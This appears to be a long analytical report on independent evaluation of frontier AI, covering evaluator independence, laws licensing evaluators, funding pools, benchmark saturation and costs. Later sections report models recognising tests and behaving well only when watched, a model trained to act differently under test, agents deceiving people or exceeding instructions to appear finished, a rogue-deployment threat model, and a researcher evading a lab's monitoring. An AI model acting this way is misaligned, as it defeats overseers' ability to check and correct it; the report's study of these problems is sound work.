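The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, calls on labs to use evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that do no other significant business with a frontier lab, and that take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls on every lab to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and more than 200 have signed since.

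They also want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators should be able to contact the company's board directly. A lab could redact only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time.

Protection from retaliation is the condition most directly related to leniency. It covers lawsuits and calls for funding to continue even if the findings are unflattering. If labs kept to it, an evaluator would have much less to fear from writing a harsh report. It is also the hardest condition to check, because a lab that doesn't renew an agreement can nearly always give another reason. The letter only requests these conditions, and the contracts OpenAI signed two months later provide less access to staff than it asks for.

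### Gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He invents an evaluator called Andy, who starts an AI company with his sister and persuades their father to invest. Andy then gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman says none of the checklist's specific questions would catch any of this.

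Bak-Coleman is right about the employment question. It covers only people who work for a lab "simultaneously", so it misses anyone who left last month or starts next month. Academic journals usually cover a longer period, and *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one person on METR's study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question. That answer was correct given the question's wording. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them anyway. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist for that report doesn't mention the researcher's previous job.

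The general duty to disclose covers both cases, so an evaluator who hid a job offer would arguably be breaking the standard. But evaluators must decide for themselves what is relevant, and people are bad at judging their own conflicts. Asking them about the past four years and any current job talks would be an easy fix. Disclosure is probably too weak for job talks, though. AEF-1 already keeps people who own a few of a lab's shares off the team, and someone negotiating a salary with the lab has a more immediate reason to please it.

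The clause on control has a narrower gap, because it covers only the company under evaluation. A rival lab could control the evaluator without breaching the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He adds that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a tie would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient. Disclosure deals with this problem reasonably well, because readers can see which way the bias would run.

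His objection about donors is stronger. A donor with a large stake in a lab could fund an evaluator of that lab, and the checklist has no question about this. Individual evaluators' policies don't fully address the problem, because METR's and Transluce's rules cover whether a donor works for a lab, not whether the donor owns shares in it. An evaluator could ask its largest donors whether they hold a direct stake in any frontier lab and publish the answers. Some donors would object, but this information matters more for judging the evaluator's independence than most of what the checklist covers.

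Finally, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't do anything about evaluators' hope of future access. This is true of any standard for evaluators, because the lab decides whom to invite. Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

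### Shared staff, donors and ideas

Closing all these gaps would not satisfy the critics who think the whole field is too close to the labs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces the links between the Forum's members, the labs and a group of charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at one of these charities. A member of METR's board was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

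Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether publishing the full details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment", and thinks it plainly would. David Sacks has criticized METR on similar grounds, for its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

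The two critics probably want different things. Bak-Coleman regards the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity as crankish, so he has reason to worry both that evaluators exaggerate some dangers and that they go easy on the companies. Shared beliefs can lead to both problems. A team that takes catastrophic risk seriously has little reason to play it down, but it may place too much trust in a lab whose staff share its worries, and it may pay little attention to ordinary harms. Kalkar and colleagues quote staff at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees and warn of a "monoculture" with similar ideas about which risks matter.

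The main objection to independence rules is that few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at the labs. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked at a lab in the past four years would leave only evaluators whose lab experience, if any, ended by 2022, before GPT-4 came out. That is a good argument for letting former employees take part if they disclose their past employment. It doesn't justify letting evaluators own lab shares or discuss jobs with labs, since they can sell shares or postpone a job application without losing expertise.

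Evaluators need to know how to test a model, but that doesn't justify taking money from a lab's shareholders. METR raised far more in 2026 than it had asked for, so it could probably afford to be more selective about its donors.

Career links also don't show that any particular report was biased. METR publicly contradicted what Anthropic said about its own progress, despite the ties that Sacks objects to. The Forum's letter suggests using several evaluators with different viewpoints, which would help much more if they came from different circles than if they all came from this one. Signatories from outside this circle include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. A lab that wanted to answer Bak-Coleman's criticism could invite people like them to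 send a team.

### Laws that require a test, and laws that approve the tester

Several legislatures have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated. Most of the details below come from Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the American laws and bills as of October 2026. In their comparison, the laws already passed tend either to require a test or to approve the people who run it.

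| Measure | Status | Who is tested | Who approves the evaluator, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No authority specified; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 | No company is obliged to take part | The state's Government Operations Agency, for "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
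| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | Applies to auditors | Auditors register with the same agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 as a pilot | AI systems whose owners volunteer | The state selects up to five expert-led organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The Department of Commerce, by licence |
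| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress, not law | Frontier developers | No licence needed |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Signatories' riskiest general-purpose models | The developer appoints an evaluator it considers qualified and independent |

Illinois is the only state in the comparison that will require labs to accept an outside audit, starting in 2028. A lab there may still be able to replace an evaluator it finds awkward, because the law doesn't put any authority in charge of choosing or approving auditors. Much depends on how strictly "financially independent" is interpreted. A strict reading would exclude an auditor that depends on a lab's fees, but a loose one would exclude only an auditor that the lab owns or invests in. Illinois would then have something close to the old system in Gujarat, where factories had to buy an audit but could choose the auditor.

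California will approve evaluators, but it doesn't require labs to use one. Approval should keep out the least competent firms and give customers and insurers a list to consult, but a lab can still choose the most lenient evaluator on the list. Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether labs should have to embed evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

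Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by offering "evidentiary support" in civil cases to those whose systems pass, so the result may help a company defend itself if sued. That will probably attract more companies than an appeal to public spirit, but it rewards passing, and a company that mainly wants legal protection will look for the most lenient evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Connecticut sets the risk standards itself and limits the pilot to five evaluators, which should keep out the most lenient ones if officials choose well.

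A bill in Ohio, which the legislature had not passed by October, would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This provision is useful, and the other bills could copy it.

The FRONTIER AI Act is the strongest of the American measures on paper because it would both require labs to be assessed and license the assessors. It has some support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. Labs would be assessed every six months, but Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, so a lab might release two or three models between assessments. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested. Assessing the company's general practices would partly solve this problem,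 but it would reveal less about any particular model.

Licensing also gives the government a way to pressure evaluators. An administration that disliked METR could refuse it a licence or delay the decision. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political changes, and point out that it need not be part of the government. They also say it should never run evaluations itself. But the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", a discussion draft circulated in Congress in June, would give most of the licensing to CAISI, which already tests models.

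The same draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would meet part of the Forum's demand for protection against retaliation, since a lab could no longer threaten to sue over an honest report. But people harmed by a model couldn't sue an evaluator that had carelessly called it safe, so evaluators would risk less by being lenient. Limiting the protection to lawsuits by labs would keep most of the benefit.

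Anthropic's draft is much weaker. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Evaluators often find something alarming but cannot show that disaster is imminent, and the draft would let the government do little about most such findings.

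The best argument for the draft is that it limits political interference. Officials couldn't use a licence to silence a critical evaluator, and they would need a judge's agreement to stop a company they disliked. But a company that expects to be tested has proposed a very high bar for acting on the results. That is what people usually mean by regulatory capture, and it would be a reason for suspicion even if every clause had a sensible defence. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

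The EU relies partly on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risk, but a company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one it has already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means in practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

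The Commission can evaluate a model without an invitation from the lab. The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026) examined draft rules that spell this out, under which the Commission could get a model's weights, the systems it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. An evaluator working under those powers wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the lab, because the lab couldn't end the relationship. It would still need to stay on good terms with the Commission, which has political and economic interests of its own.

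### Will compulsory audits become a formality?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to get the cooperation they need to change anything important. Bauer-Kahan sees more danger in voluntary testing, which a company can do for show to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

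They are probably both right, but about different companies. A lab that already invites strict evaluators in may become more guarded once its lawyers have to worry about what an audit could trigger. But an audit requirement would also force a lab that publishes nothing to produce something. This second effect seems more important, since the public knows least about the companies that cooperate least. If a legislature requires an "audit" without saying how deep it must go, though, labs will do the least that qualifies as one.

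One way to specify the depth is to grade audits. In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. They wanted auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. According to RockCyber, a cybersecurity consultancy, they thought every frontier developer should start with AAL-1 and the most advanced should aim for AAL-2 fairly soon. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

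Grades like these would make it harder for a lab to describe a light review as an independent audit, because a reader could see that it was an AAL-1 and ask why it wasn't an AAL-2. But the grade doesn't show who chose the auditor or how hard the auditor tried, so a lab could still look for a lenient auditor to do an AAL-2 review. Companies could also treat AAL-1 as a sufficient credential and seek nothing higher. A law could counter that by requiring a higher level for more capable models and raising the requirement as auditors learn how to meet it.

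Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This would make superficial testing riskier for evaluators, though mostly for tests that don't involve secrets. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator should be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise a company could pass by withholding so many documents that the evaluator found nothing wrong.

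### Paying evaluators from a pool

Even a licensed evaluator carrying out a compulsory test has a reason to be lenient if the lab chooses and pays it. Kalkar and colleagues propose, in some detail, a fund that would take both decisions away from the lab.

The law would require each company to pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on how complicated its models are, how much they have changed and what access the work requires, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. The idea comes partly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors and which listed companies have to fund. The plan goes considerably further than that precedent, because listed companies' fees pay for the supervisor and the companies still hire their own auditors. A closer model is American drug regulation, where companies have since 1992 paid fees towards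 the government's review of their trials.

A fund administrator would collect the fees and hire the evaluators. It would be part of the body that licenses evaluators but have separate management, and neither labs nor evaluators would help run it. A public authority would approve its budget, and an outside accountant would audit it every year. Besides ordinary evaluations, the budget would cover training, new methods, public reporting and administration. It would also include a protected reserve for investigating incidents and repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work.

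The administrator would choose an evaluator by asking for bids. Each bidder would submit a plan setting out the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it would need. A committee would reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure before comparing prices. Its members would serve fixed terms and stand aside if they had a conflict of interest. If several bidders qualified, they could take turns or compete. The lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

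The evaluator would be paid in stages, as it finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and the administrator wouldn't see the findings. The licensing body would check randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints, and it could make an evaluator redo poor work at the evaluator's own expense. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

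In the earlier invented example, the lab's business was worth $10 million to the evaluator, a harsh report had a 0.3 chance of losing it, and a lenient report had an expected cost of $2 million in lost reputation. Suppose that $6 million of that business is fees and $4 million is the value of seeing unreleased models. If the fund pays the fees regardless of the report's findings, a harsh report risks only the $4 million. Its expected cost falls from $3 million to 0.3 × $4 million, or $1.2 million. That is less than the $2 million expected cost of a lenient report, so the evaluator does better by being harsh.

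The fund alone would change very little for METR, which takes no fees from labs and depends on them only for access. The assigned evaluator therefore also needs a legal right of access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator set out what it needs and the licensing body decide whether the request is proportionate. If the company objected, an arbitration authority would make a final and binding decision. With the fund and the right of access in place, a lab would have no fee to withhold and little control over access, but it could still offer jobs to the evaluator's staff.

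The evaluators would now have to please the administrator, which is a big improvement because the administrator doesn't profit from a clean report. But the proposal would pay evaluators for using certified staff and following an approved plan, and a team can do both without looking very hard. It might even discourage a team from following up something unexpected, because the licensing body would have to review changes in scope or budget. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack got much of their best evidence by going back for data they hadn't known to ask for. Kalkar and colleagues do allow exploratory work if the report labels it as such, but how well this worked would depend on how quickly officials approved changes.

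The labs could also influence the fund less directly. There are few frontier labs, so each would supply a large share of the money and have good reason to lobby over the size of the fee. The committee would need experts, who would mostly come from the same small circle as the evaluators. Many of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, including the administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators and validate their methods. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as the science matures, which is sensible, but labs would go on choosing their own evaluators for some years.

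They also want the system to cover ordinary businesses that use AI, and harms well short of catastrophe. They point out that a model may need independent checking when it screens job applicants, even if it needs none when it drafts emails. This is a reasonable criticism of laws written entirely around disasters. But two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from a much larger market for independent checks. The wider coverage would also require the same few experts who are needed for work on catastrophic risks.

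Labs could pool money for evaluations without waiting for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed in July 2025 that they pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing them together and providing the first money. This would be quick, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding in principle. But the Forum's members are the companies under evaluation. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a more careful voluntary arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and the board's members have contracts with the trust rather than with Meta. However, the board depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low.

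Another option is to diversify funding. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that nonprofit evaluators take money from companies, governments and donors, depend on no single funder, and keep companies off their boards. An evaluator could adopt these rules immediately and could then survive losing any one lab's money, but it would still need that lab's permission to test its next model.

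## Can tests keep up with more capable models?

An evaluator with steady funding and a legal right of access still needs tests that work on the next model, and these are getting harder to make. Models now do so well on many older tests that evaluators learn little from the scores. Harder tests cost much more to build and run, and models can often tell when someone is testing them.

### When every model scores near the top

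A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it can no longer tell them apart. In early 2025, the best model got 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The use of tools makes the comparison inexact, but in under two years models have clearly gone from answering few of the questions correctly to answering most of them.

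*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models how tests become less useful as AI systems improve. A question's usefulness is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is its difficulty and c is the ability of the best AI systems. φ peaks when the two are equal, so a question is nearly useless if every system gets it right or every system gets it wrong. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have trained on the question or similar ones. The test's validity, B, is the sum of its questions' usefulness, weighted by importance. The variance of the random error in a score is proportional to 1/B², so it quadruples if progress makes half of an equally useful set of questions too easy. The exact square comes from how the model is set up, but real tests also become less precise as their questions become too easy. Esposito and Zhang note that systems overtook human scores on SuperGLUE, a language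 test, within 18 months of its introduction.

A saturated test can still settle a safety question. A model that completes nearly every task on a test of breaking into computer networks has shown that it can break into them. But the test can't show how much further the model could go, or whether it has reached the next threshold. High scores can also mislead. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

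### Where METR's time horizon stands

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but estimating it requires tasks that the model fails. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model's chance is one half. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, many values of h fit the results about equally well.

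In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its progress report that month, METR (2026) explained that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

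In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR couldn't have used that set of tasks to check either view, because both concern time horizons above 16 hours.

Near saturation, small choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined possible errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. If these times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from each other, every time horizon could be 2.3 times too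 high or too low. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis.

The doubling time seems more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A steady doubling also doesn't mean that difficulty is rising steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So METR's measure is much better evidence that models are improving quickly than of what a particular model can do, which is what a decision to release it mostly depends on.

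METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' ability to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR had to estimate how long people would take on the longest tasks, so the scale is less certain for the best models.

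METR can also use fewer tasks and study each one more closely. Its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September used five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Five tasks are too few for a precise score, so METR's conclusions depend more on its judgment about what the results mean for AI research as a whole.

### What a harder test costs

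Suppose an evaluator compares a model with people by paying three experts $150 an hour each to attempt an eight-hour task. That costs 3 × $150 × 8, or $3,600. After three doublings in length, the task takes 64 hours and the comparison costs $28,800, or $2.88 million for 100 such tasks. Three doublings take 21 months if task lengths double every seven months, as METR originally found, and less than nine months at the 89-day rate.

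The actual cost would probably be higher. METR averages the times from successful attempts only, so if half the experts fail, the evaluator must pay for six attempts to get three usable times. These figures also leave out the cost of designing the tasks and checking that they work.

Running the model can cost even more. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. In one study, it allowed up to $10,000 in computing and running costs per attempt, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If every attempt at all 100 tasks cost that much, testing one model would cost $6 million. The evaluator can reuse the human times for the next model but must pay for the computing again.

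Some tests need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A hundred would cost $5 million to $10 million. The evaluator would then have to choose between reporting the flaws, which would spoil the test, and leaving the software's users exposed. One frontier lab suggested that its model could find new flaws by itself, which would save money but leave the evaluator with the same choice.

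METR has found a cheaper way to compare models with people on some tasks. In the study with the $10,000 limit, it used a public contest in which volunteers had already made 82 improvements to the training of a small language model. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR could then compare six models with nearly two years of human effort without paying anyone to repeat it. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved gains of about 1.5% and 1%. But METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain, and few dangerous abilities have a public contest with records this good.

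Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of good test questions to rise faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that the best models fail. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on tests, since much of the benefit goes to the public. This is a good argument for public or charitable funding, though it doesn't show how much would be enough.

### When a model recognises a test

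Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, creates a problem that more funding doesn't solve. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asking which are which. They report the result as AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

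*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements of how well models detect that they are being evaluated. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Other researchers looked at whether models mentioned being evaluated without being asked. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about it in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

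Li and colleagues built an updated test from 746 transcripts, 413 of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use. They asked 12 models questions such as whether an interaction came from a benchmark or from real use and, for each model, chose up to five questions that worked best. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts were different. Li and colleagues also found that models rated transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini, so such tests partly measure writing style.

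A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so these scores are best treated as an upper limit. Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they mention that they are being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. Recognising a test also seemed to affect behaviour in Apollo and OpenAI's anti-scheming study.

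Good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if a faulty model would also behave well. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that a sound model passes the test 99% of the time, and a faulty one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a fault falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 2%.

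Now suppose the faulty model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 84% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After a pass, the chance of a fault is still about 8.6%, so the evaluator has learned very little. Repeating the test many times doesn't help much if the model recognises it every time. A bad result is still informative, although Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

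According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give Anthropic an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Its decision gave readers less information about the model than a score would have, but a favourable score might have reassured them without good reason.

### From "it can't" to "it won't"

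The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing. This argument is attractive because it holds whatever the model is inclined to do and whether or not its safeguards work. Once the model can do the dangerous thing, a lab that wants to go ahead has to argue instead that the model won't do it or that safeguards would stop it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows how much the evidence for these arguments differs. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents inside four labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. To judge what the agents could do, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the labs used the agents. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from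 an active investigation. The second conclusion still depends on what the agents can't do, and METR expected it to weaken within months.

To judge what agents would do, METR relied mainly on real incidents, the incentives created by training, and the labs' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This evidence supports a fairly narrow claim about what the agents won't do, and it depends on labs noticing and reporting incidents.

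An argument that safeguards make a model safe needs evidence about the whole system. METR found that labs' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and got past it with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks this matters because the most advanced models still need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning.

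The argument from safeguards still depends partly on models being unable to do hard reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators have to keep testing this, as METR did on four benchmarks, and retest the safeguards whenever a lab changes them. Labs will need more of this testing as they lose the argument that their models are too weak to be dangerous, even if the old capability tests become less useful.

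### Keeping the questions private

One response to these problems is to keep test questions secret, so that labs can't train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and the University of British Columbia, simulated how this might affect a market for AI models. Six model developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing about a month. An evaluator published scores, and funders, a regulator and the media reacted to them. Language models made the strategic decisions for the developers and other institutions in some runs, and simple rules determined those decisions in others.

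Each developer had a level of ability in six areas, including coding, communication and safety. Each benchmark assigned weights to these areas, and customers weighted them by their own needs. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When the evaluator stopped publishing the questions and their weights, the gap shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few.

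The gap between a model's test score and its customers' satisfaction can widen when the test questions are private, because those questions may reward different abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on communication. Its customers care equally about both, so their satisfaction is the average, 0.7. A public benchmark that gives coding 60% of the weight and communication the rest scores the model 0.74. If the private questions raise coding's weight to 80%, the score is 0.82, and the gap triples from 0.04 to 0.12. The private test is then a worse guide for these customers, even though nobody has cheated.

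Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, since they chose many of the rules that produce the gap. User satisfaction is also different from catastrophic risk. Their result is still a useful warning that keeping a test secret doesn't make it measure the right thing. Secrecy doesn't prevent saturation either, because an easy question is still easy if it's secret. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test.

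Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly, while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. This seems sensible, especially if independent reviewers can inspect a sample of the questions.

### Looking inside models and at real use

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. That is well above chance, but far from reliable enough to rule out evaluation awareness in a particular model.

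Some researchers have gone further and changed models' internal activity. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work on a fault that researchers introduced themselves, but a fault that arose by accident might be harder to find. Li and colleagues point out that outsiders can't use these methods on the leading commercial models, which is another reason evaluators want to work inside labs.

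A lab's internal records can show what tests miss. METR's study of Anthropic used an index of many benchmarks, which can keep rising after some of them saturate. However, outsiders can check little of the study because of the redactions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users.

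Figures from real use are a valuable check on test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, yet newer agents from OpenAI failed more than half of real research tasks that would take people two to four hours. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures measure different things. But METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. OpenAI's figure also has a limitation, since the company chose what to measure and did the measuring.

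Real incidents are useful because nobody staged them. The Hugging Face attack revealed cooperation among hundreds of agents, which a test of a single model could not have shown. But the agents were working on a benchmark at the time, so the attack isn't a clear example of behaviour outside a test. Incidents also come too late to prevent the harm they reveal, and a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety if the lab's monitoring is poor.

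### Letting models write the tests

If expert time is the main cost, AI models might eventually do much of the test design. METR has tried this by asking models to design new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR staff didn't consider any of the results useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

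Evaluators would still have a lot to check even if much better models wrote the tests. A model might write a test that covers the wrong thing, or share a blind spot with the model being tested, especially if both come from the same lab. Designing good evaluations is also part of AI research, so a model that could do it reliably would be closer to automating that research, which is one of the dangers METR is trying to measure.

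## Can the supply of evaluators grow fast enough?

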